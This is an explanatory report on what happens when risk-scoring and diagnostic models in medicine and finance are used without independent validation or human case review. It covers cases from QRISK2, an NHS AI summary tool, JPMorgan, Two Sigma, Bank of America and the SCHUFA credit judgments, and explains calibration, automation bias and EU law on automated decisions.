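# AI Risk Models and Diagnoses Used Without Independent Review in Finance and Medicine

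## What independent validation and second review mean

Banks, insurers, hospitals and clinics use software to estimate risks and suggest diagnoses. A model here is a method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent validation is the testing of a model by people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. Second review, or case review, is a qualified person's check of a single output, such as a diagnosis or loan decision, before it takes effect. If an output takes effect without that check, the use is autonomous. Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on a model that is wrong, or misuse one that is sound.

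*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. Lenders generally do not know how the agency calculates a score, and SCHUFA, which could have checked this one, said that its clients made the lending decisions.

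The medical example comes from a general practice in London. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that a healthy man in his twenties without diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary from Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, which listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina. He had gone to hospital around that time with tonsillitis. A member of staff had noticed the mistake but, according to an NHS representative, saved the uncorrected version by accident.

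### Four points at which a check can stop an error

Developers test a model first, usually by holding back part of their data, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring how well it predicts the part they held back. This internal validation catches overfitting, in which a model too flexible for the amount of data captures random noise along with the real pattern. It cannot show how well the model will work for people elsewhere, because the held-back cases come from the same place as those used for fitting. Developers also choose which results to publish.

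In independent validation, outsiders check a model's assumptions and data and test it on cases the developers never had. They can find a mistaken theory or an inflated claim of accuracy. Whether the model is then changed depends on their standing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by experts with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed. Outside validators cannot see what happens after a particular bank or hospital connects the model to its own records.

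Local validation, which tests a model on the data of the institution that will use it, is meant to close that gap. A British case shows why it is needed. Family doctors used a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. The MHRA (2016), Britain's medical device regulator, investigated the version built into SystmOne, a records system from the company TPP, and found code mapping errors, or errors in matching entries in the record to the calculator's inputs. An NHS letter printed by the doctors' magazine Pulse warned that scores since 2009 might be wrong wherever the software had filled in the form from the record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the data by hand got correct scores. NHS England (2017) confirmed that the web calculator and those in other records systems did not have the fault. Retesting the formula would therefore have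 missed the error, but comparing SystmOne's scores with the web calculator's for a varied batch of patients could have revealed it years earlier. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports the scale of the problem, though the MHRA judged the overall risk to those patients to be low.

Small sample sizes can make local validation impractical. By a common rule of thumb, a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 2% of patients have the disease, the study needs 5,000 to 10,000 patients, more than a small clinic is likely to have.

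Validation finds models that are wrong on average, while case review is meant to find individual wrong outputs, so neither can replace the other. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand patients a 20% risk of falling ill, and only a hundred do. A validator with all thousand results can see that the estimates are twice as high as they should be. A doctor reviewing one of those patients cannot, because one patient staying well is consistent with a 20% risk. A model can also pass every statistical test and still give an absurd answer for one patient because somebody filed another person's blood result in the record. Only someone who looks at that record will notice, and only if they have something to compare the output with. A loan officer who sees only a score can approve or refuse the loan, but cannot really review the score without other information to check it against.

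### The measures

Most published claims about a model rest on its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (a patient with the disease, a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in an outside test. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no patient would then appear to need advanced surgery.

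Calibration is how closely a model's estimated risks match what actually happens. If a well-calibrated model estimates a 10% risk for each person in a large group, about 10 in 100 of them turn out to have the condition.

A decision threshold is the estimated risk at which somebody acts. It should follow from how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is. If treating a sick patient brings a benefit *B* and treating a healthy one does harm *H*, then at risk *p* the expected benefit of treatment is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Treatment is worthwhile when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds *H*/*B*. Choosing 10%, a common threshold for ADNEX, means judging the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour to be nine times the harm of unnecessary surgery. When asked, clinicians from different countries accepted thresholds from 5% to 40%. The same arithmetic applies to loans. A lender that loses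 ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a default risk of one in eleven, about 9%.

Poor calibration does harm when decisions depend on a risk threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an outside test of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, despite the tiny difference in AUC and the nearly twofold difference in how many men were selected for treatment.

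Two further measures describe a model's performance at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a model flags 200 patients, 80 of whom are ill, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%. In a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 patients are ill, the same model with the same error rates would flag 16 of the 20 ill patients and about 131 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value would fall to 11% because the illness is rarer there.

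### Why a model that worked in one place fails in another

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give that change in the mix of patients as one of three reasons for their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. In one study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. When researchers tested a model of deaths from COVID-19 on patient groups from 16 countries, it overestimated risk overall, with about 65 deaths for every 100 predicted. For a new hospital, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so no single outside test could have shown whether the model would overestimate or underestimate risk there. Lenders face the same difficulty when they apply a score built on one group of borrowers to another.

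Institutions also record data differently, and a model can come to depend on one institution's practices. Researchers trained a neural network to detect hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images from the same sites. When they compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases matched for age, sex, pain and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases for the scanner used and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs of how the hospital handled the patient. The developer's test could not reveal this because the held-back images came from the same scanners and reflected the same ordering habits.

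A model can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Using a model can also reduce its accuracy, because if doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, the predicted deaths do not occur. In banking, a change in products or in the economy can make a model's estimates inaccurate, as better surgery did with EuroSCORE.

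Models are usually less accurate on data from outside the setting where they were developed. For 104 models of heart disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data, though about a third of that fall occurred because the outside patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk. The review *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* also found a decline in most studies that allowed a direct comparison. The best-known example is the records company Epic's sepsis score, which many US hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it.

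### From fixed formulas to generative AI

How to check a model depends on its type. For a fixed formula, such as the ratio of a borrower's debt to income, a validator checks the arithmetic, the inputs and whether the rule makes sense. The Federal Reserve's guidance does not count simple arithmetic as a model. In a statistical model such as a regression, the weights come from data, but a validator can still read each one and ask why, for instance, a higher income should raise the estimated risk of default.

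Machine-learned models, such as the hip-fracture network, may have millions of weights that can't be interpreted individually. Validators therefore have to judge a model by its behavior, testing it on new sites and subgroups, comparing it with simpler models, and running matching exercises like the one with the scanners. They can still use AUC and calibration, because the output is a probability that they can compare with the outcome.

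Generative AI produces text, images or code, and there is often no single outcome to compare its output with. A summary of a hospital letter is one example. Testers should still count the errors in a sample of summaries, but a low count offers limited reassurance when one error may be a whole illness that the source document never mentioned. Somebody has to read each summary against its source. This makes case review, the check that failed in London, the main safeguard.

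### Automation bias

Case review depends on the reviewer's attention, which the output can weaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, separates two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both among people who prescribed with software. They overlooked dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared and acted on false alerts. Correct alerts reduced their mistakes, so simply telling staff to distrust the software is poor advice.

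Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, and experiments with radiologists suggest that even long experience does not remove the bias. Generative AI may make it worse, since fluent prose can sound more certain than is justified. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

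### How firmly a failure is established

Accounts of failed models vary widely in how much evidence supports them. The strongest are those established by a court, a regulator or a study, but exactly what each established still matters. The MHRA found that the errors in SystmOne existed. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled on a point of law, holding that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The CJEU took the statement about refusals "in almost all cases" from the German court. The woman's claim that her data were wrong remains an allegation. A study establishes what happened to its participants under its conditions, which may differ from ordinary practice.

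A settlement without admission is weaker evidence than a judgment. The company has agreed to pay or to change its conduct, often under an order whose findings it neither admits nor denies, so the terms are certain but the accusation has not gone to trial. An allegation, such as one in a complaint that opens a lawsuit, is one side's account. Press reports range from rumour to careful documentary work. Nolan's report is among the careful ones, because Fortune examined the patient's records and the NHS representative conceded the error. The link between the false summary and the screening invitation is still an inference, and Nolan presents it as one.

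The best-documented failures in finance involve conventional quantitative models with little or no AI. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, recalls that before the 2008 crisis banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide under stress and that received too little independent challenge. These cases are still relevant to AI because the faults were largely ones that any model can have: incorrectly entered data, assumptions that nobody outside the team had questioned, and use beyond the original purpose. The Federal Reserve's guidance applies the same principles to conventional models and to AI, but it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks by itself). The older cases are a weaker guide to these systems because generative AI can write a false but convincing medical history,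 an error unlike a trading model's mispricing of a bond.

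## Trading and investment models used without adequate checks

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades. Early that year, the bank replaced the model that measured the CIO's risk, and the estimated risk fell by about half. A management task force at the bank and a US Senate subcommittee investigated, and each published a report in early 2013.

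### What value-at-risk measures

Both models estimated value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a portfolio's one-day VaR is $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. One common method calculates what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days, ranks the results, and reports the 25th-worst. Banks set limits on VaR, so the figure affects how much risk traders may take. It also affects what shareholders learn about the bank's risk.

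VaR has weaknesses even when it is calculated correctly. It does not measure how large the loss will be on the one day in twenty when losses exceed the VaR figure. It also assumes that prices will move much as they did in the past, and that the bank can sell at around the market price. The CIO's positions were too big to sell at that price. By the end of March 2012, according to the California forecasting centre CLUCERF, rumours of a "Whale" at JPMorgan were circulating in the credit derivatives market. Other traders bet against him because they expected him to have to unwind his positions eventually, and a sample of past price movements could not include the effect of those bets.

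### How JPMorgan approved the new model

In January 2012 the CIO went over its VaR limit of $95 million, and at the end of the month the new model took effect. Using that model, JPMorgan first told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million, well within the limit. In May it went back to the old model and raised the figure to $129 million, which was well over the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records a concern that the change of model may have kept the bank from disclosing its risks adequately.

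A lower estimate can come from a better model, and staff at the CIO thought the old one overstated the risk. The bank should have worried instead about who built the replacement. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings, describes an analyst who worked for the traders, had never created a VaR model, and was under pressure to finish quickly. Bank policy allowed this, and it also let him operate the model himself with trading data that had to be uploaded manually each day.

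JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was outside the CIO, examined the new model. According to the task force, the reviewers saw that the CIO calculated VaR by hand in a series of spreadsheets and considered this error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the CIO would automate the work. Neither they nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether it had. The reviewers also asked for only limited back-testing and did not study the results closely enough.

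Back-testing compares each day's VaR with the gain or loss that followed, and reviewers can run it on past data before approving a model. It is good at catching large errors. If daily results follow a bell curve and a fault halves the 95% VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. In a quarter with 60 trading days, that is about twelve days instead of three. The test needs accurate prices, though, and JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter results because of doubts about how the CIO's traders had valued their positions.

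The CIO's own risk managers were in a weak position to object. The finance magazine CFO reported the task force's finding that some of them did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. US regulators had set out the need for effective challenge only the year before, in guidance known as SR 11-7.

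### The spreadsheet error

One fault was in the formula that measured how much certain rates had changed relative to their level. The model's developer meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every change. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, for example, the formula gave a change of 20% (2 divided by 10) instead of 40% (2 divided by 5). Halving the changes made the market look less volatile, which lowered the VaR.

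The formula error may not fully explain why the new VaR was about half the old one. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not say how much VaR fell as a result, whether the error affected every instrument, or when it entered the spreadsheet. The new model also differed from the old one by design, so VaR might have fallen even with the correct formula.

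Anyone who had typed in 4 and 6 and worked out the answer by hand would have found the mistake in minutes. Such mistakes are common. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) points out that people mistype data and formulas, and colleagues add more errors as a file circulates. JPMorgan's own reviewers eventually found the problem. In May 2012, as losses grew, a member of the Model Review Group re-examined the model, and the results persuaded the bank to return to the old one. The division error was discovered after that.

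### How far the model contributed to the loss

On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to a later order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The bank also stated in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls were effective. The eventual loss was about three times the amount disclosed.

JPMorgan's CIO lost money because its traders built a huge position that they could not exit cheaply. The new model's low VaR removed one obstacle by bringing the office back within its limit, which allowed it to keep adding to the position. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reported that the task force blamed errors in the model for masking more than $6 billion in losses. This overstates the model's role, because VaR estimates what a bank might lose, while the bank learns its actual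 losses from the prices of its positions.

The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits, across five measures, in the first four months of 2012. Managers largely disregarded the breaches or raised the limits. A correct VaR seems unlikely to have stopped the trades when so many other warnings had not. The model probably made the loss larger, but neither investigation estimated by how much. The facts are better established than in most such cases because JPMorgan admitted them in the SEC's 2013 order, although that order concerned the bank's controls and disclosures more than the model's design.

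### Aegon and Transamerica: models sold before anyone confirmed that they worked

JPMorgan's reviewers examined the model before traders relied on it, but the SEC found that AEGON USA Investment Management (AUIM), an adviser affiliated with the Transamerica insurance and investment group, used models without first confirming that they worked as intended. Between July 2011 and June 2015, AUIM and its affiliates sold and managed funds and investment strategies based on these models, and investors put billions of dollars into them. According to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018), one inexperienced junior analyst had developed the models alone, and they contained numerous errors.

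The analyst was inexperienced, but an expert's model would also have needed independent review. AUIM had no one with both the skill to rebuild the calculations and the authority to hold back a launch. The companies made this worse by telling investors that AUIM's models would drive the investment decisions, so a manager who overruled an odd result would have been departing from the product customers thought they had bought.

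Customers had little chance of finding the errors because they could see only their returns. Suppose a fault in a model lowers a fund's return by one percentage point a year. Someone who reads the code can find the fault in an afternoon, but an investor has to detect it in returns that vary by about 10 points from year to year. The uncertainty in the average return after *n* years is 10/√*n* points, so it takes 400 years for the missing point to be twice the uncertainty. Comparing the fund with a similar one that has no fault might help, but even if the gap between their returns varies by only 2 points a year, the same calculation gives 16 years, which is still far too long to be useful.

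Someone eventually found the errors, but the SEC's announcement does not identify who. According to the announcement, AUIM and Transamerica Asset Management, which also advised on the products, stopped using the models when they learned of the errors but did not tell investors why. Stopping was the right decision for the portfolios, but withholding the reason kept investors from deciding whether they still trusted the managers, or from asking what the errors had cost them.

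The SEC found that Bradley Beman, AUIM's former global chief investment officer, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the mutual funds' models worked. It also found that he and Kevin Giles, a former director of new initiatives, had contributed to failures in AUIM's compliance procedures for developing and using models. Beman agreed to pay $65,000 and Giles $25,000. The SEC announced no charge against the analyst.

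The four Transamerica companies agreed to pay $97.6 million, all of it to go to affected investors. The total included about $53.3 million in disgorgement, which takes back money gained through misconduct, along with $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty. It therefore doesn't reliably show how much the errors cost investors. The companies and both executives settled without admitting or denying the findings.

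### Two Sigma: changes to models already in use

Even a thorough validation covers only the version of a model tested. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades on forecasts from computer models, kept the settings of its live models in a database that staff could change without approval. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that employees had recognised such weaknesses by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address them until August 2023.

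In the meantime one of its modellers made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, altering settings that controlled how far a model's forecasts could overlap with those of the firm's other models. A firm that runs many models relies on them being wrong at different times. Two unrelated bets of equal size carry about 1.4 times the volatility of one, because their ups and downs partly cancel, while two identical bets carry double. A model that duplicates others' forecasts can look profitable on its own but add little to the portfolio beyond a larger position in something the firm already holds.

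The changes led Two Sigma to make investments that it would not otherwise have made. Some of its clients did worse as a result and others did better. The clients who gained had no reason to complain, which may have made the problem harder to notice. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had done worse. It also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

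Two Sigma lacked safeguards that are ordinary in software. A company can require a second person to approve any change to a live model, and it can compare the settings in use each night with the approved ones and raise an alarm if they differ. Neither step requires understanding the forecasts. Two Sigma's staff had already done the difficult part by recognising the weakness, but the firm did not act on it for more than four years.

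The firm eventually discovered the changes. According to the law firm Foley, prosecutors allege in an indictment that Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, then altered the models again to hide what he had done. They charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. The SEC's case against the firm does not depend on these allegations. An accidental change to the same database could have gone live just as easily.

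The SEC's order also covered agreements in which Two Sigma required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC treated this requirement as an obstacle to whistleblowing. Former employees are sometimes the only outsiders who know how a firm's models work, so such a clause closes off one of the few ways a regulator might learn of a fault.

### Bank of America: a threshold that its own tests contradicted

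Bank of America tested its model regularly, and for years the tests showed that the model was missing suspicious transactions, which US banks and brokers must report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The bank used a system called Event Processor to decide which alerts to investigate. The SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026) explains how the system worked, because Merrill, the bank's brokerage arm, also relied on it.

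Event Processor grouped related alerts and scored each group. A group that reached 20 points became a case for an investigator. No one investigated groups that stayed below 20, so the system's use was autonomous for those groups. Alerts dropped out of the system after 13 months. Some high-risk factors counted for only one point, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), an account of FinCEN's order. A customer could in principle set off 19 such alerts in a year without anyone opening a case.

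A bank that investigates only high-scoring alerts learns nothing about the low-scoring ones. Bank of America addressed this by investigating a random sample of the alerts it would normally ignore. It measured the share of sampled groups that required a report, which is the positive predictive value of a band of scores. Legal 500 gives this share as 38% to 45% for groups just below the threshold of 20. The SEC found that some groups below 20 had higher rates than groups above it, which means the score ranked those groups in the wrong order and moving the threshold alone would not have fixed the problem.

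The cut-off was hard to defend. If 40% of ignored groups would have led to a report, investigating them would produce about two useful investigations for every three wasted ones. Ignoring them makes sense only if a wasted investigation does at least two-thirds as much harm as a useful one does good. The bank had set the threshold by judgment, without such a calculation. In any case, the law does not let a broker weigh those harms and benefits. A broker must report when it has reason to suspect a crime, and the SEC concluded that the samples gave Merrill such a reason.

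The bank left the threshold at 20 until December 2023. FinCEN's findings, as Legal 500 recounts them, suggest that cost was a large part of the reason. When the bank lowered the threshold, it expected investigations to double and thought it would need about 750 more staff. A 2021 revision had reduced the risk weights overall, and the bank had presented it as a way to cut the caseload with a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 the global head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had produced an unfavourable result, and the second version concluded that the system was "working as intended."

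After lowering the threshold, the bank reviewed old alerts and found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more reports, covering almost $4 billion in transactions. Because these figures come from the bank's own review, they are better evidence of harm than an outside estimate would be, but they do not show how much crime earlier reports would have prevented.

Investigators were short of time even for the cases that reached them. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) cites findings by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. From 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured never went to an investigator. In 2024, there was a backlog of 200,000 unassigned alerts. Another part of the software automatically released payments if an alert matched one that an analyst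 had cleared as a false alarm, so one analyst's mistake could be repeated indefinitely.

The regulators objected to how the bank supervised its software, not to automation itself. The OCC (2024) had already faulted the bank for a "systemic failure" to give its monitoring system appropriate thresholds. Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all, and the systems they describe follow fixed rules. Another finding points away from excessive trust in software. According to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*, FinCEN criticised the bank for waiting for inquiries from the police and other banks when its own controls should have found the activity first. In several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with an outside prompt of this kind.

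In 2022, a bank's compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of an online car-auction business after opening more than 100 cases on it without learning where its money came from. The team that managed the relationship called the business "a large and valued client," and in March 2023 the bank decided to keep it as a customer under a plan to reduce the risk. More accurate scores would not have helped, because the reviewers already had the evidence but lacked the authority to act on it.

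The U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026) puts FinCEN's share at $1.2 billion, which includes $750 million for the OCC. Bank of America admitted that it had wilfully broken the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and said it was far along in fixing the problems. Its admission covers more than Event Processor, including weak checks on accounts held for foreign financial institutions, so the penalty is not for the scoring error alone. Merrill had settled with the SEC in June for $7.5 million without admitting the findings. Under the October settlement, Bank of America must pay for an outside review of past transactions and submit its monitoring system to independent examination.

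## Automated credit scores and the right to human review

Consumer lenders use a cut-off much as Bank of America used its threshold of 20 points, but they apply it to people seeking loans. A credit agency or the lender itself estimates the probability that an applicant will repay and converts it into a score. The lender sets a minimum score and refuses most or all applicants who score below it.

Many scores are totals of points, with some added for each year in the same job and some taken off for a missed payment. Developers often scale the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that at 600 points twenty people repay for each one who defaults, and that every 20 points doubles the odds. At 580 points, ten people repay for each one who defaults. The lender in the earlier example loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it would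 break even at 580 points and set its cut-off there.

Some lenders automatically refuse applicants who score just below the cut-off. Others send borderline applications to a loan officer, or have an officer sign off every decision. An applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the officer weighed the whole file or only glanced at the score before signing off. This difference matters legally in Europe because European law restricts decisions that software makes alone.

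### SCHUFA and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

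The woman who lost a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. If the judges had accepted SCHUFA's position that only lenders made decisions, she could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its method and the lender did not know it.

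The CJEU avoided this result by reading "decision" broadly enough to cover the outcome of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the score affected the woman significantly because banks rarely lend to people with low scores. The Court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature on the refusal does not change this, since the Court looked at the calculation, in which no person takes part.

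The Court did not specify how often a low score must lead to refusal before a bank counts as relying on it "strongly". If banks lent to 40% of low scorers after reading their bank statements, the same formula might fall outside Article 22. An agency's legal duties therefore depend on how banks use its scores, which it may not know.

The judges did not examine whether SCHUFA's score predicted repayment. German law comes closer to addressing that question by allowing companies to use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. It also forbids scores built from addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision could make SCHUFA's scoring lawful, because it covers the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that issue to the Wiesbaden court, but held that any national law authorising automated scoring must require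 appropriate statistical procedures, steps to correct inaccurate data, and a right to human intervention. A company probably could not prove that its procedures are appropriate without some form of validation.

### The right to an explanation

People can do little with a right to contest a score if they do not know what went into it. In the case behind a later CJEU judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay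 €10 a month.

The Vienna court's expert thought that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account of its method matched the scores it had produced.

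The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough. A company might instead tell an applicant how much different data would have changed her score. For instance, she might learn that without one unpaid bill her score would have been 590 instead of 570, above the cut-off of 580. If she had in fact paid the bill, she would know what to dispute. If the deciding factor was her age, she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint.

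A company can still give a false explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet apparently did, and the applicant usually has no way to check it. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets is therefore probably the more useful part of the judgment. A company that wants to keep its method secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An authority that has the formula and the applicant's data can recalculate her score, which would provide an outside check of that score but would not show whether the formula predicts repayment well.

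Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert it to the decision.

The European Commission has since proposed to loosen Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, the proposal would turn the ban into a permission with conditions. A lender could treat an automated refusal as necessary for a contract even if a member of staff could have made the same decision. EDRi warns that human intervention in areas such as credit could become a formality. The change may not survive negotiations between national governments. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments' draft of 20 February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appears to leave Article 22 as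 it is. Any change also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

### Earnest: what a state alleged about models and underwriters

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The agreement, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, details the state's allegations about how the lender's staff and models worked together. Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation, so the following account of its conduct is the state's.

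Earnest first applied automatic refusal rules to applicants, then a quick score, and finally a risk score that recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until June 2023, one of the rules refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, which grants permanent residence. Earnest applied this rule without considering whether applicants could repay, and before they had submitted a full application, so a human reviewer would have had almost nothing to read.

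Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans also used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. This may help to predict defaults, but it penalises applicants for other people's records. The state alleged that this variable was more likely to lower the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants than those of white applicants. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which occurs when a rule doesn't mention race but still weighs more heavily on one group. A lender can look for it by comparing approval rates between groups with and without the variable. According to the state, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a written certification.

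Human judgment did not make up for the missing tests. Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation, but the state alleged that ordinary underwriters could overrule the models on both approval and price until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider and no written guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and Earnest had no practice of recording why. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate these decisions. Such a model would be more consistent than the underwriters, but only because it would apply their preferences to every applicant.

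US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. At the lender Earnest, staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes lacked some of the factors its models used, such as the college default rate, so they picked a different reason. When the software produced no reason, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant but could not see how it had reached that result. An employee in this position probably could not review the decision either.

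Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using college default rates and school rankings, and drop the green-card rule. It must now test its models and automatic refusal rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also have ways to confirm that every reason it gives for a refusal is accurate, and controls to keep overrides from breaking fair-lending law. After an initial review, it must report to the state each year for three years.

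The testing that the agreement requires need not be independent, because Earnest can choose whether to hire an outsider to help with the initial review. The required tests cover discrimination but not poor prediction, whereas US bank examiners ask about both in banks' credit models.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly, placing duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. This includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), set prices for life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Suppliers must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, measure its accuracy, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it.

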